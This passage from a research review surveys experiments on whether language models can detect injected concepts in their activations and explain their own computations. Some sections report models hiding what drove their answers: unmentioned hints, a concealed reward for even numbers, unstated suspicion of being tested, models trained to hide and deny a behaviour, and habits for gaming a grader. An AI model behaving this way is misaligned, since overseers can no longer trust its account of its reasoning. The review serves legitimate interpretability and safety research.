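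If similarity explains Llama's advantage in predicting itself, a near-twin should predict Llama almost as well as Llama does, and be wrong mainly when the two models would name different countries. Binder and colleagues had no such pair, but repeating their training with near-twins like Song and colleagues' would show how much of the advantage comes from similarity alone.

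## Can a model detect and report changes in its own activations?

A model can't learn from stored facts what its activations are at a given moment, and its reports about them are hard to check. If a model writes that it is thinking about bread, researchers rarely know whether that is true. In concept injection, researchers add a known pattern to the model's activations and ask whether it notices anything, so they can compare its answer with what they added.

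### How concept injection works

In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) tried this on nine of Anthropic's Claude models. To make a vector for bread, Lindsey gave a model the prompt "Tell me about bread", recorded the residual stream just before the reply, and subtracted the average recording for many other words. The subtraction removes what all such prompts have in common, such as the request for information, and leaves roughly the model's representation of bread.

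While the model processed a different prompt, Lindsey added the vector $v$ to the residual stream $h$ at one layer:

$$h_{\text{new}}=h+\alpha v$$

$\alpha$ is the strength of the injection, which started just before the question and continued throughout the reply. The injection worked best about two thirds of the way through the network, with $\alpha$ at 2 or 4.

The prompt told the model that a researcher could inject "thoughts" into its mind, then asked whether it detected one and, if so, what it was about. Another model graded the replies. A successful reply had to be coherent, claim a detection, name the right concept, and make the claim before mentioning the concept. Without the last condition, a model could succeed by reading the concept in text it had already written. In one such case, the model first denied any injection, then described its mental state as its "typical amphitheaters",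 noticed the odd word, and changed its answer.

### What Claude reported

At the best layer and strength, Claude Opus 4.1 met all these conditions about 20 per cent of the time. In 100 trials without an injection, none of the publicly released models reported one. The lack of false positives matters as much as the success rate, because a model that always answered yes would also report every real injection.

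The model usually missed weak injections, while very strong ones made it ramble about the concept or write gibberish. Sometimes it denied an injection that was plainly affecting it. With the vector for "ocean" in its activations, it wrote, "I don't detect an injected thought. The ocean remains calm and undisturbed." It was best at detecting abstract nouns such as "justice" and "betrayal".

The model also had to be told what to look for. When Lindsey asked only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, injections raised the share of yes answers from 20 to 42 per cent, but only 2 of 50 replies suggested any awareness of the injected concept.

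Lindsey tested some simpler explanations. The same vectors produced no extra yes answers to unrelated questions whose answer was no, which is evidence against a general bias towards yes. Lindsey also changed the prompt so that a model that detected nothing could talk about any concept. The success rate was still 18 per cent, which suggests that the model was not claiming detections just to bring up an injected concept such as bread. The model also did not simply mistake the injection for text, since it could copy out a sentence correctly and still name the concept that Lindsey had injected while it processed that sentence.

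In another experiment, Lindsey put the word "bread" into the model's reply, where it made no sense, and asked about it afterwards without mentioning injections. The model answered that the word was an accident. But when Lindsey also injected the vector for bread into the activations before that word, the model answered that the word was intended. Its answer seems to have depended on its earlier activations, and not just the text.

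### Four criteria

Lindsey counts a model's description of its internal state as introspective awareness if it meets four criteria. The first is accuracy, and the second is grounding, which means the description would change if the state did. A model that correctly calls itself a transformer may only be repeating what it learned in training, in which case its statement is accurate but not grounded.

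Internality means that a state must influence the model's description of it from inside the network, not through text the model has already written. For example, a model fails this criterion if it infers its temperature setting from a sentence it wrote about elephants.

The last criterion, metacognitive representation, excludes answers that translate a state directly into words. Suppose an injection makes a model likely to say "love". When asked what it is thinking about, the model begins with the usual "I am thinking about", and the injection makes it add "love". The answer is accurate, grounded and internal, but the model did not need to represent the fact that it was thinking about love before it wrote the word.

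The yes-or-no question makes this kind of shortcut harder, since a bias toward saying "bread" doesn't produce a "yes". Lindsey treats this as indirect evidence of a metacognitive representation but acknowledges that the experiments don't demonstrate one. A crude detector such as Singh and colleagues' threshold rule would also answer the question correctly, though it doesn't represent any thought.

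### Noticing without naming

Researchers outside Anthropic can't alter Claude's activations, so they have repeated the experiment on open-weight models, which anyone can download. Lederman and Mahowald tested 821 concepts on two of the largest, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. Neither model reported an injection in the control trials (30 for Qwen and 50 for Llama), where nothing was injected. Qwen detected between 3.6 and 53.9 per cent of injections, depending on the layer, but named the right concept at most 13.9 per cent of the time.

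Qwen named the wrong concept 4,733 times, and 3,542 of those answers were "apple", which was also Llama's most common mistake. The models tended to name common, concrete, pleasant things whatever the injected concept was. If they had partial access to the concept, their mistakes should have been related to it, such as "cake" for bread. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the detection is content-agnostic, meaning that a model can detect that something is unusual without identifying what it is. They compare this to Nisbett and Wilson's account of how people make up a plausible explanation afterwards.

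Another experiment supports this separation. The prompt normally includes a short "Ok" from the model before the question. Lederman and Mahowald replaced it with the injected word, such as "Bread", so that the model seemed to have said it unprompted. In Qwen, this raised correct naming of the word by up to 17.7 percentage points and detection of the injection by up to 11.4. Without an injection, the substituted word never led either model to report one.

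Some of their controls weaken this result. At many layers, an injected Qwen was as likely to report an injection in another model as in itself. Even at a layer where it did much better, it claimed in 29 per cent of trials to feel as though it had hands, and in 16 per cent it agreed that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. These rates were lower than the rate at which it reported its own injections at that layer, so some of the effect remains, but a good deal of it seems to be a tendency to agree with strange suggestions.

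### Detection that doesn't reach the answer

A model may register an injected vector and still answer "no" when asked whether it detects one. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) tested this by measuring the probability of "yes" instead of the model's answer. They injected a vector while Qwen2.5-Coder-32B processed the first part of a conversation, then removed it before asking the question. Because the text of the first part was fixed in advance, the model could detect the injection only from traces in the stored results that attention heads read from earlier positions.

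With a plain question, the probability of "yes" was 0.2 per cent without an injection and 0.3 per cent with one. When the researchers added a document explaining how a transformer can draw on its earlier internal states, along with the abstract of Lindsey's paper, the probabilities rose to 0.8 and 39.9 per cent respectively.

They also used the logit lens, a technique that applies the network's last step to the vectors in earlier layers, to see which word the network would be most likely to produce if it stopped at each layer. After an injection, the probability of "yes" came close to 100 per cent around layer 60 of 64, and the final two or three layers lowered it again. Lederman and Mahowald saw a similar late drop in their larger models.

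Results with other prompts make it doubtful that the document taught the model how to introspect. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues averaged the model's success rates with and without an injection, so guessing would score 50 per cent. The model scored 70 per cent with the explanatory document and 84 per cent with a vague question about whether some concept seemed particularly salient, together with meaningless filler text. Telling the model, falsely, that somebody had changed its weights worked about as well as telling it the truth. In Llama 3.3 70B, the explanatory document lowered the score from 75 to 38 per cent.

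The vague question is also easier to answer without introspection. If bread is prominent in the activations, a model can answer that bread is salient without representing anything about its own state. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues accept this and don't claim to have found second-order monitoring.

Pearson-Vogel and colleagues did find that the later layers carried information about which concept they had injected. Given a numbered list of nine concepts and the most favourable prompt, the model picked "programming" 99.9 per cent of the time and "death" 89 per cent, though it never picked "cats" or "bread". Lederman and Mahowald reconcile this with content-agnostic detection by arguing that the result shows that the injected pattern is still there, not that the model has recognised it as an injection. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues concede this.

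### How a default "no" gives way

In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026) looked for the mechanism in Gemma 3 27B, a 62-layer model. They used transcoders, separately trained approximations that break a layer's activity into a large number of features, many with a recognisable meaning.

They found what they call gate features in the later layers, which are active by default and promote the answer "no". Earlier layers, just after the point of injection, contain hundreds of thousands of evidence carriers, features that respond to injections in particular directions. For instance, injecting "granite" activates one for geological terms, while others respond to more general things such as interjections. If the evidence carriers suppress the gates enough, the model reports an injection instead of answering "no".

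Macar and colleagues tested this by changing the features directly. Resetting the gates to their normal values during an injection cut the detection rate from 39.5 to 10.1 per cent. Copying the gates' values from injected runs into runs without an injection made the model falsely report injections up to 25 per cent of the time. Removing all the evidence carriers for the most important gate roughly doubled that gate's activity. Removing only a few had little effect on detection, because each contributes little.

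This arrangement would explain Qwen's "apple" answers. Many carriers feed into the same few gates, so the signal reaching the gates contains little information about the concept. Macar and colleagues found that naming the concept depends on largely separate mechanisms in later layers.

Nobody trained these models to detect injections, and they don't have the ability after pretraining. The pretrained version of Gemma reported an injection about 40 per cent of the time whether or not there was one. In OLMo, a model whose developers publish each stage of its training, the ability first appeared with direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers. Fine-tuning on the better answers alone didn't produce it. Macar and colleagues showed that the ability depends on the comparison between answers, but it remains unclear why learning to prefer one answer to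 another makes a network sensitive to injections.

Other parts of training seem to hide the ability. Developers train models to refuse some requests, and a single direction in the activations largely controls whether they refuse. Removing that direction raised Gemma's detection rate at a low injection strength from 10.8 to 63.8 per cent, and its false positive rate from 0 to 7.3 per cent. One explanation is that refusal training also teaches models to deny having thoughts.

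### Finding the altered word

When a model is asked whether something was injected into its activations, the injection may simply make it more likely to answer "yes". Asking where the injection happened avoids this problem. A comment on the forum post *skepticism about introspection in llms* describes such a test with five sentences, in which larger models located the injection more accurately.

Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, used ten words with labels such as the digits 0 to 9. They injected a concept vector at one of the words or did nothing, without changing the visible text. The model had to answer with a label or "none". Only the first token of the answer counted, so the model had no text of its own to read and the researchers needed no other model as a judge. They repeated the test with letters and number words as labels, and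 with the labels in shuffled order. The table gives averages over all six versions:

| Model | Right word after an injection | "None" without an injection |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 54% | 89% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 44% | 63% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 66% | 88% |

Guessing at random among the ten words would be right 10 per cent of the time. The averages include some poor results. With shuffled digits, Llama correctly answered "none" in only 13 per cent of the trials without an injection. Zou and colleagues used only the 300 concepts that had worked best for each model in earlier trials, so the table shows the models' performance on favourable concepts.

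To find the attention heads responsible for these reports, Zou and colleagues ran each prompt with and without an injection and copied the outputs of selected heads from one run to the other. A set of 32 heads in the middle layers, 3 to 4 per cent of the total, affected whether the model reported any position. They call these gate heads. One or two router heads in a later layer affected which position it reported. When the researchers made the router heads attend to a different word's position, the models most often named that word instead.

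To test how the two groups work together, the researchers took the gate heads' outputs from a run with an injection at one word and the router heads' outputs from a run with an injection at a different word, then copied both into a run with no injection. The models named the router heads' word in 38 to 40 per cent of these trials and the gate heads' word in only 3 to 5 per cent. But the router heads need the gate heads to produce a report. When the researchers reset the gate heads to their normal values, the models mostly stopped reporting positions, even though the router heads still supplied the location.

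Macar and colleagues had found that no single attention head mattered much, probably because their task was different. Like Lindsey, they kept the injection going while the model answered, so the signal was already present where the model produced its answer. In the ten-word test, attention heads had to carry the signal there from an earlier position. Both studies found a stage that holds back the report unless enough evidence arrives.

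### Is it only a bias towards yes?

Zou and colleagues report that Hahami and colleagues traced part of the apparent detection in yes-or-no tests to a general shift towards answering "yes". According to Macar and colleagues, Godet similarly found that in one model an injection shifted answers towards "yes" about as much for "Do you believe that 1+1=3?" as for the question about injected thoughts. *Introspection or entropy?* makes the same kind of comparison and concludes that current open models don't meet the conditions for introspection. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues found almost no shift on easy factual questions, but a shift of up to 26 percentage points on questions that models often get wrong, such as whether snakes have eyelids.

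Some models are biased towards answering "yes", but that bias can't fully explain the results. If a vector caused detection just by pushing the model towards "yes", its opposite should push the model towards "no". Macar and colleagues took pairs of concepts that Gemma detected well and injected the difference between each pair's vectors in both directions. For 23 per cent of pairs, the model reported an injection in both directions. A bias towards "yes" also wouldn't help a model pick the right word out of ten. Hahami and colleagues still found an effect in their own harder test, which used ten sentences, and Godet's model did better than chance on a task without yes-or-no answers.

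### Injected thoughts and manipulated prompts

Singh and colleagues object that success in Lindsey's experiment can't show whether a model is reporting that somebody altered its activations or that something is unusual, because both are true in exactly the same trials. They accept that concept injection meets their condition of privileged access, since the text contains no trace of the injection, but they deny that the condition is met by experiments in which models predict labels derived from their own activations.

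They separated these with a third type of trial, in which they left the activations alone and added text to the prompt stating that the model was obsessed with a concept such as sushi. When Gemma 3 27B could choose only between an injected thought and nothing, it reported an injected thought in 11 per cent of the trials with real injections and 48 per cent of those with the manipulated prompt. This mistake isn't very damaging by itself, because the prompt had put the concept into the model's processing and "injected thought" was the closest answer available.

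The researchers then offered prompt manipulation as a third answer. With one version of the instructions, Llama 3.1 70B responded as follows:

| What the researchers did | "Nothing" | "Injection" | "Prompt manipulation" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 66% | 12% | 22% |
| Injected a vector | 22% | 40% | 38% |
| Manipulated the prompt | 55% | 17% | 28% |

Llama noticed most of the injections but attributed them almost equally often to injection and to the prompt. With other instructions, it performed near chance. None of the models that passed the two-answer test could reliably tell the two interventions apart. Singh and colleagues conclude that these models may be detecting irregularity in general.

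The table also shows that Llama answered that nothing had happened in more than half of the trials with a manipulated prompt, although the prompt said repeatedly that everything was about sushi. Llama could have noticed this just by reading the prompt, so it may not have understood the task. The injections were also most detectable in very early layers (layer 2 of 80), where changing the activations is hardly different from changing the input. Lindsey's injections worked best much later in the network. The experiment therefore shows that success with two answers isn't enough, but it is weaker evidence about what Claude does.

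*LLM Introspection* (Shiller, 2026), published in December by Eleos AI Research, repeated the existing experiments on a wide range of models and tested how well the results can be explained without introspection. Shiller calls the overall picture fairly messy. Other factors, including the models' trained habit of denying that they have mental states, can account for much of the apparent metacognition and generally undermine the case for introspection. The most plausible candidates for introspection are the leading companies' own models, which outsiders can't test this way. Shiller argues that it is now up to researchers inside those companies to show that their models are different.

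### Does detecting an anomaly count as introspection?

Zou and colleagues reply that anomaly detection isn't an alternative to introspection. A report meets Lindsey's criteria if it depends on an internal change, doesn't pass through the model's text, and isn't a direct translation of the change into words, even if the model can't tell where the change came from. People can likewise notice that they feel odd without knowing whether they are ill or have had too much coffee. Singh and colleagues partly agree, allowing that a genuine monitor could detect a change without identifying its source.

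Zou and colleagues also argue that their models don't respond to just any anomaly. When they injected random vectors of the same size, the models located them 0 to 7 per cent of the time and reported no more injections than in trials without any. But the comparison isn't entirely fair, because they selected the concepts for being easy to locate and didn't select the random vectors. In Lindsey's experiments, Opus 4.1 detected sufficiently strong random vectors in 9 of 100 trials.

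The injections were also made in the first four layers and were three to six times as large as the activations at the chosen word, so they almost replaced the word with something else. Still, the models didn't treat the injections like out-of-place words. When Zou and colleagues replaced the chosen word with the name of the concept and injected nothing, the models picked it out only 1 to 11 per cent of the time.

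These experiments give the open models a fair claim to introspection in the broad sense, because their reports depend causally and internally on a change in their activations. It is less clear whether the models have the second-order representation that Singh and colleagues require. A gate feature might represent "nothing unusual is happening in my processing", or it might only make the word "no" more likely until enough other features suppress it. Singh and colleagues suggest that it would help to know whether the feature responds to many kinds of abnormality, whether it separates abnormality from its usual signs, such as unusually large activations, and whether the rest of the network uses it for other purposes, such as hedging an answer. Gemma's gates respond to injections in many directions. Zou and colleagues leave open whether their gate heads respond to other kinds of disturbance,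 or do anything when nobody has asked about an injection.

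## Can a model describe how it reached an answer?

A model that detects "bread" in its activations may still have no information about what the network does with it. A procedure is the series of steps that lead from a question to an answer, such as the rule that two attention heads follow to find "Okafor". To check a model's account of its procedure, researchers first have to discover the procedure in some other way, as they have for simple addition.

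### Two ways to add 36 and 59

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds two-digit numbers in a single forward pass. They used a type of transcoder to approximate the model's neurons with 30 million features. They then drew attribution graphs, which show how features activate one another on the way to an answer.

For 36 + 59, the graph has two main parallel pathways. In the approximate one, features for a number near 36 and a number near 60 activate a feature for sums near 92. The other is exact but handles only the last digits. A 6 and a 9 activate a feature that works like one entry in a memorised addition table, and this feature activates another for sums ending in 5. The number near 92 that ends in 5 is 95, which is the model's answer.

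When the researchers asked the model how it got 95, it replied that it had added 6 and 9 to make 15, carried the 1, and then added 3, 5 and 1. This is the method schools teach, but the graph shows a different one. Someone who carries can't finish the tens column until the ones column is done, whereas the network's two pathways run in parallel. A pupil who forgets to carry gets 85, but the network would probably make the same mistake because its rough estimate was too low, say 88. Anyone who believed its explanation would therefore look for the fault in the wrong place.

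The researchers found the same pathways in the conversation, so the model hadn't changed methods for it. They also tested the last-digit feature in a case that doesn't look like arithmetic and confirmed that it affects answers. In a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, the model predicts the year of publication by adding the volume number to 1959, the year before the journal's first volume. When the researchers replaced the feature for 6 + 9 with the one for 9 + 9, the prediction changed from 1995 to 1998.

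Goodfire's *a geometric calculator* describes a module that adds numbers by solving several small problems in parallel. For 6 + 8, it computes the remainders that the sum leaves when divided by numbers such as 2, 5 and 10. These are 0, 4 and 4, and the module combines them to get 14.

Attribution graphs simplify what the model does, and Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from them for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. But the graph for the addition example only has to be roughly right to show that the model's explanation was wrong.

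### Learning to add and learning to explain

A model learns to add and to explain addition in separate ways. When a training text contains "36 + 59 =", the loss depends on the probability the model gives to 95, so training strengthens whatever computation raises that probability. When a text explains how to add, the loss depends on how well the model predicts the words of the writer, who probably learned to carry. The loss does not compare the explanation with the features that produced the sum.

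If training had produced a network that really did carry digits, that network would have learned to give the same explanation. The explanation would then be true only by luck. It would meet Lindsey's accuracy criterion for introspective awareness but not the grounding criterion, because it wouldn't change if the procedure did.

The main obstacle is probably training rather than lack of access. The intermediate results "near 92" and "ends in 5" leave traces at the position where the model computed the sum, and attention heads can read such traces in later forward passes. A model could in principle learn to report them, but ordinary training doesn't reward it for doing so. Like the shoppers who praised identical stockings, the model gives a reason that sounds plausible to anyone.

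### Does written reasoning give the real causes?

A chain of thought can cause a model's answer because it comes first, unlike an explanation written afterward. On long problems, the answer often has to depend on the chain of thought, because models can carry out only a few steps without writing them down. But the chain of thought may still leave out something that determined the answer.

In 2023, Miles Turpin and colleagues gave models example questions whose correct answer was always option A. The models then chose A more often on new questions and wrote reasoning to support that choice, almost never mentioning the pattern. In later experiments, Yanda Chen and colleagues added hints to multiple-choice questions and found that reasoning models often used a hint without mentioning it.

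*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes similar omissions in a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6. In one case, a user asked it to solve an arithmetic problem with a code tool. The correct answer was 491, but the researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. The model reported 491 and didn't mention the conflict. An attribution graph indicated that the model had already worked out 491 while reading the question, and that this influenced its answer more than the tool's result did.

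In another case, researchers asked the model for a random odd number, and it always gave one. When they added a line of code rewarding even numbers to its instructions, it almost always gave an even number, such as 42, and never mentioned the reward. Comparing the two sets of instructions is enough to identify the cause without looking inside the network. These cases don't show how often such omissions occur, and the effect of the reward depended heavily on the exact prompt.

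Even a chain of thought that mentions every influence on the answer describes only the steps between forward passes. If a model writes "36 + 59 = 95, so the total is 95 pounds", the text accurately records that the model used the sum but doesn't describe how it added the numbers.

### Training the missing link

If ordinary training never compares a model's explanations with its computations, researchers can add training that does. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) surveys research on networks' internal mechanisms and lists six orientations in the field. One is "introspective interpretability", in which models interpret themselves.

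Li, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, used existing analysis tools to produce correct answers about a model, then fine-tuned copies of that model to give those answers. The questions covered three subjects:

- **Features.** The researchers inserted a feature's vector into the input in place of a word and asked what activates it. If the feature responds to "Tokyo", "NYC" and "Paris", a good answer is "city names".
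- **Activations.** The model normally completes "Paris is the capital of" with "France". The explainer had to predict what would happen if the researchers copied some activations from "Rome is the capital of" into that run.
- **Inputs.** The model answered a multiple-choice question that ended with a hint such as "Hint: A". The explainer had to predict whether and how the answer would change without the hint.

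The table shows how often explainers got the whole answer right when the model to be explained was Qwen3-8B:

| Explainer | Changed activations | Removed hint |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, trained to explain | 64% | 83% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, trained to explain | 54% | 58% |
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 5% | 9% |

The untrained Qwen predicted in only 8.6 per cent of cases that a hint would change its answer, although the researchers had chosen the questions so that about half the answers did change.

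Reusing Qwen's ability to answer questions could explain much of the success with hints. A copy of Qwen can process the question without the hint to find the answer Qwen would give. This would show that the hint mattered, but not how it affected the computation. The questions about activations require more, because the explainer has to predict the effect of a change inside the network. Even then, it predicts the result of one change at a time and doesn't describe the steps in between.

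### Does a model explain itself better than another model can?

Qwen's advantage over Llama in the table fits what Li, Guo and colleagues call the privileged access hypothesis, that a model can learn to explain itself more accurately than other models can learn to explain it. They tested this further with features of Llama 3.1 8B. The next table gives two scores, both out of 100. One rates how closely the explainers' descriptions of features matched reference descriptions. The other measures how well a description of a whole activation vector predicts where in a text the vector is active.

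| Explainer | Features | Whole activations |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, the same model | 76 | 50 |
| Llama 3 8B, an earlier version | 77 | 49 |
| Qwen3-8B | 70 | 21 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 64 | 13 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, with vectors aligned beforehand | 74 | 34 |
| Description of the most similar known feature | 59 | 39 |

The much larger Llama 3.1 70B did worse than the 8B model, so general ability wasn't decisive. Self-explanation also needed fewer examples. With 0.8 per cent of the training data, Llama 3.1 8B reached 71 per cent of its final score on features, while Qwen reached 35 per cent of its final score, which was lower than Llama's.

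But the earlier Llama did just as well as the model itself. This suggests the advantage comes from a shared representational space, not from a model's special access to itself. If two networks represent "city names" with nearly the same vector, one can interpret the other's vectors as if they were its own. The 70B model's results support this. Its vectors have a different length, so the researchers had to translate the smaller model's vectors for it. When they fitted the translation to matching activations before the main training, its score on whole activations rose from 13 to 34. Li, Guo and colleagues also found that explainers did better the more their activations resembled the target's.

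A copy of a model shares its internal code, which is a practical advantage and a reason to use the copy to study the model. The shared code isn't evidence that the copy represents the model's vectors as its own, because a nearly identical model with the same advantage would be only a well-placed observer.

### Asking questions about activations

Activation Oracles, which are unrelated to reflective oracles, are models fine-tuned to answer any question about another model's activations. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained them on about a million examples. These included questions about the instructions a model had received, yes-or-no questions about a text, and tasks in which the oracle had to predict the words before or after the point where the activations came from.

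An oracle starts as a copy of the model it will examine. The researchers insert an activation vector $v$ at a placeholder in the oracle's prompt by adding it to the residual stream $h$ after the second layer:

$$h'=h+\lVert h\rVert\frac{v}{\lVert v\rVert}$$

This gives the added vector the same length as $h$, whichever layer it came from.

In one test, 20 models had learned to give hints about a secret word, such as "moon", without ever saying it. The oracle named the word in 21 per cent of cases, compared with 4 per cent for the best earlier method that used the models' internals. Its training data included no activations from fine-tuned models. Karvonen and colleagues note that the oracle often guesses wrongly, expresses no uncertainty, and doesn't reveal any mechanism behind its answers.

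Such methods are easy to overestimate. Suppose the original prompt mentions the United States and the question is about the country's currency. An explainer could recover "United States" from the activations and answer "dollar" from its own knowledge, without learning anything about what the examined model knows. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, tested this on tasks from earlier studies. A Llama model that read only the original text scored 64 per cent on average, the same as an explainer trained to read the activations. A method that needed no training scored 38 per cent. With another model, Ministral, reading the text worked better than either method.

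The researchers then fine-tuned models on biographies of invented people, so that an explainer could find details such as a person's favourite food only from the activations. When the details were invented too, both methods scored zero on every question. In the reverse experiment, the explainer had learned the biographies and the examined model hadn't. The trained explainer still gave the favourite food from the biographies 45 per cent of the time, so it was presenting information from its own training as if it came from the other model.

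Activation Oracles do somewhat better on a similar test. Karvonen and colleagues randomly assigned real foods, sports and other details to invented people, then gave each oracle the activations from a prompt containing only a name. Oracles for open-weight models answered about 14 per cent of the questions correctly, compared with about 5 per cent without oracle training, and one for Claude Haiku 3.5 reached 35 per cent. The oracles therefore extract some information that isn't in the prompt, but not reliably.

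Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Activation Oracles*, tried to make recovering the text less useful. They had another model split a chain of thought in two and write questions about the later part that would be hard to answer from the words of the earlier part. With this and other changes, the average score on their new benchmark rose from 0.24 to 0.44, where 0 is chance, but the oracles still often made things up. Asking ten times and keeping only answers given at least eight times raised accuracy on the secret words from 47 to 94 per cent, but discarded about four fifths of the cases.

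In one of their tasks, which comes close to asking about a procedure, the oracle had to explain why Qwen3-8B was about to abandon a line of reasoning. An original oracle scored 1.26 out of 5 with only the last activation and 2.10 with the last 50. That was better than Qwen did from the text alone, but still poor.

### Translating activations into text and back

Activation Oracles need training questions with known answers. Natural language autoencoders, the method in Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' title, don't. One copy of a model turns an activation $h$ into a written explanation, and another tries to rebuild the activation from that text alone. Training minimises the error

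$$L=\lVert h-\hat h\rVert^2$$

where $\hat h$ is the rebuilt activation. After training, the rebuilt activations captured 60 to 80 per cent of the variation in the originals.

Paraphrasing the explanations or translating them into French made the reconstruction only slightly worse, which suggests that the two copies had not invented a private code. The explanations also have some causal connection to behaviour. In the experiment with the odd number, the researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the explanations, rebuilt the activations and used the difference to alter the model's processing. The model then gave odd numbers much more often.

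The method can also reveal things that a model leaves out of its written reasoning. On safety tests, explanations of Opus 4.6's activations often indicated that it suspected it was being tested, although its written reasoning hardly ever mentioned this. In ordinary coding sessions, the researchers found such signs in only 2 of 50 transcripts, both about designing tests.

The explanations contain many false details, and the rate of false claims stayed about the same during training. For example, the explanation for a text about Korean historical records might name a king the text never mentions. Claims about general themes and claims that recur at neighbouring positions are more reliable. Each explanation describes the activations at one position, so a reader has to infer the procedure from a series of them. For the rigged tool, the series suggested that the model had worked out 491 early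 and returned to it later, and the researchers used the attribution graph to check this.

### Describing what fine-tuning changed

Other researchers train models to describe changes in their weights. If $\theta_0$ stands for the original weights, a fine-tuned model has weights

$$\theta_i=\theta_0+\tau_i$$

and the task is to describe the effect of $\tau_i$. Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, made 4,760 such changes. Each gave a model a favourite topic, such as American basketball, that it brought up only when a message contained a secret code. They then trained a single adapter, a small set of additional weights, on 4,660 of these changes. When they added it to a changed model and asked what topic the model had learned, the model was supposed to name it.

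On the 100 remaining changes, answers averaged 4.76 on a five-point scale with the adapter and 1.21 without it. The adapter still scored 4.58 when the trigger was an invisible character at a random position, a kind of trigger absent from its training data. But an adapter trained to name hidden topics was essentially useless for summarising news that a model had learned, and vice versa.

Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Introspection Adapters*, used larger models and much more varied behaviours. They tested their adapter on 56 models that other researchers had trained to hide a troubling behaviour and deny having it. An AI investigator identified the behaviour 59 per cent of the time with the adapter and 53 per cent with the next best tool. In one family of models, success on new examples of familiar kinds of behaviour rose with model size, from 38 per cent at 0.6 billion parameters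 to 77 per cent at 14 billion.

These adapters describe what a model does rather than how. One model that Shenoy and colleagues tested had learned dozens of habits for getting high scores from an automatic grader. The adapter revealed 16 of 52 habits but never their shared goal. In models trained to answer harmful requests written in code, it detected the willingness to comply but not the code. *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning*, a paper from August 2026, likewise defines the desired output as a description of the behavioural change.

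The adapter may not need to examine the weights, either. Bozoukov and colleagues found that one fixed vector could make a model both take risks and describe itself as risk-seeking. A change that favours basketball could similarly make the word "basketball" more likely when someone asks about topics, and the adapter might only have to make that tendency show up in the model's answer.

### From explanations to a self-model

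Of these methods, predicting the effects of changed activations comes closest to knowledge of a procedure, because someone who understands a mechanism can work out what happens when part of it changes. But a list of correct predictions doesn't describe the steps of the procedure. The explainer is also a separately trained copy, and the model that answers the question never receives its explanations, so Smith's causal connection is missing in one direction.

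The addition example suggests a stricter test. Researchers could train a model to explain many of its calculations, but not addition, and ask how it adds 36 and 59. A good answer would mention the rough estimate and the last digit. They could then replace the feature for 6 + 9 with the one for 9 + 9, as they did for *Polymer*, and ask again. If the model had a self-model of the procedure, its explanation should change with its answer, while a memorised explanation would stay the same.

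Such training needs many examples of procedures that researchers have already worked out, and attribution graphs supply these for only a minority of prompts. The examples may not have to be perfect. Li, Guo and colleagues trained a Llama model on reference descriptions of features that contained some errors, and the model's own descriptions predicted a feature's activity slightly better than the references did. But that result concerns single features, and a procedure such as addition depends on the way many features work together.

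## Can a model use information about its own state to direct its reasoning?

Like Smith's canoeist, a network gains nothing from an accurate self-model that it doesn't use. For example, it might contain a signal that its current answer is a guess but still give that answer because no other part of the network uses the signal.

In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) searched Anthropic's Claude models for representations that the models can put into words, then tested whether the models also reason with them.

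### The Jacobian lens

The Jacobian lens estimates which words an activation makes a model more likely to say, either immediately or later. Suppose somebody slightly changes the residual stream at one position in a middle layer. The change passes through the remaining layers and alters the final vectors at that position and at later ones. A Jacobian is a matrix that records how strongly each number in a final vector responds to each number in the original one. For each layer $\ell$, the lens uses an average Jacobian:

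$$J_\ell=\mathbb{E}_{t,\,t'\ge t,\,\text{text}}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right]$$

Here $h_{\ell,t}$ is the residual stream at layer $\ell$ and position $t$, $t'$ is the same position or a later one, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over positions and a thousand texts. In a question about legs, a representation of "spider" might make the model say "eight". Averaging over many texts removes such context-specific effects and leaves the representation's general tendency to make the model say "spider".

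To read an activation, the lens applies this matrix and then the network's last step:

$$\text{lens}(h_\ell)=\text{softmax}\big(W_U\,\text{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\big)$$

The function norm rescales the vector, $W_U$ turns it into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The logit lens is the special case in which $J_\ell$ leaves the vector unchanged, and it works less well in earlier layers, which don't represent words the same way the final layer does.

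The Jacobian lens also gives each token $i$ its own vector $v_i$ in every layer. There are more tokens than dimensions, so combinations of these vectors could produce practically any activation. Gurnee and colleagues therefore define the J-space as the set of points that combine only a few of them:

$$\sum_i c_i v_i,\qquad c_i\ge 0,\quad \text{at most } k \text{ of the } c_i \text{ above zero}$$

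They usually set $k$ to 25 or less. The J-space part of an activation is the nearest such point, and it accounts for at most a tenth of the variation in the activations. In Claude Sonnet 4.5, the main model they studied, the lens shows meaningful content from about a third of the way through the network, but in the last few layers it mostly shows the next word.

### Reporting, controlling and reasoning

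When the researchers told Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and then name it, the lens showed "soccer" just before the model wrote the word. They then replaced the soccer component of the activations with an equally large rugby component, and the model named rugby instead.

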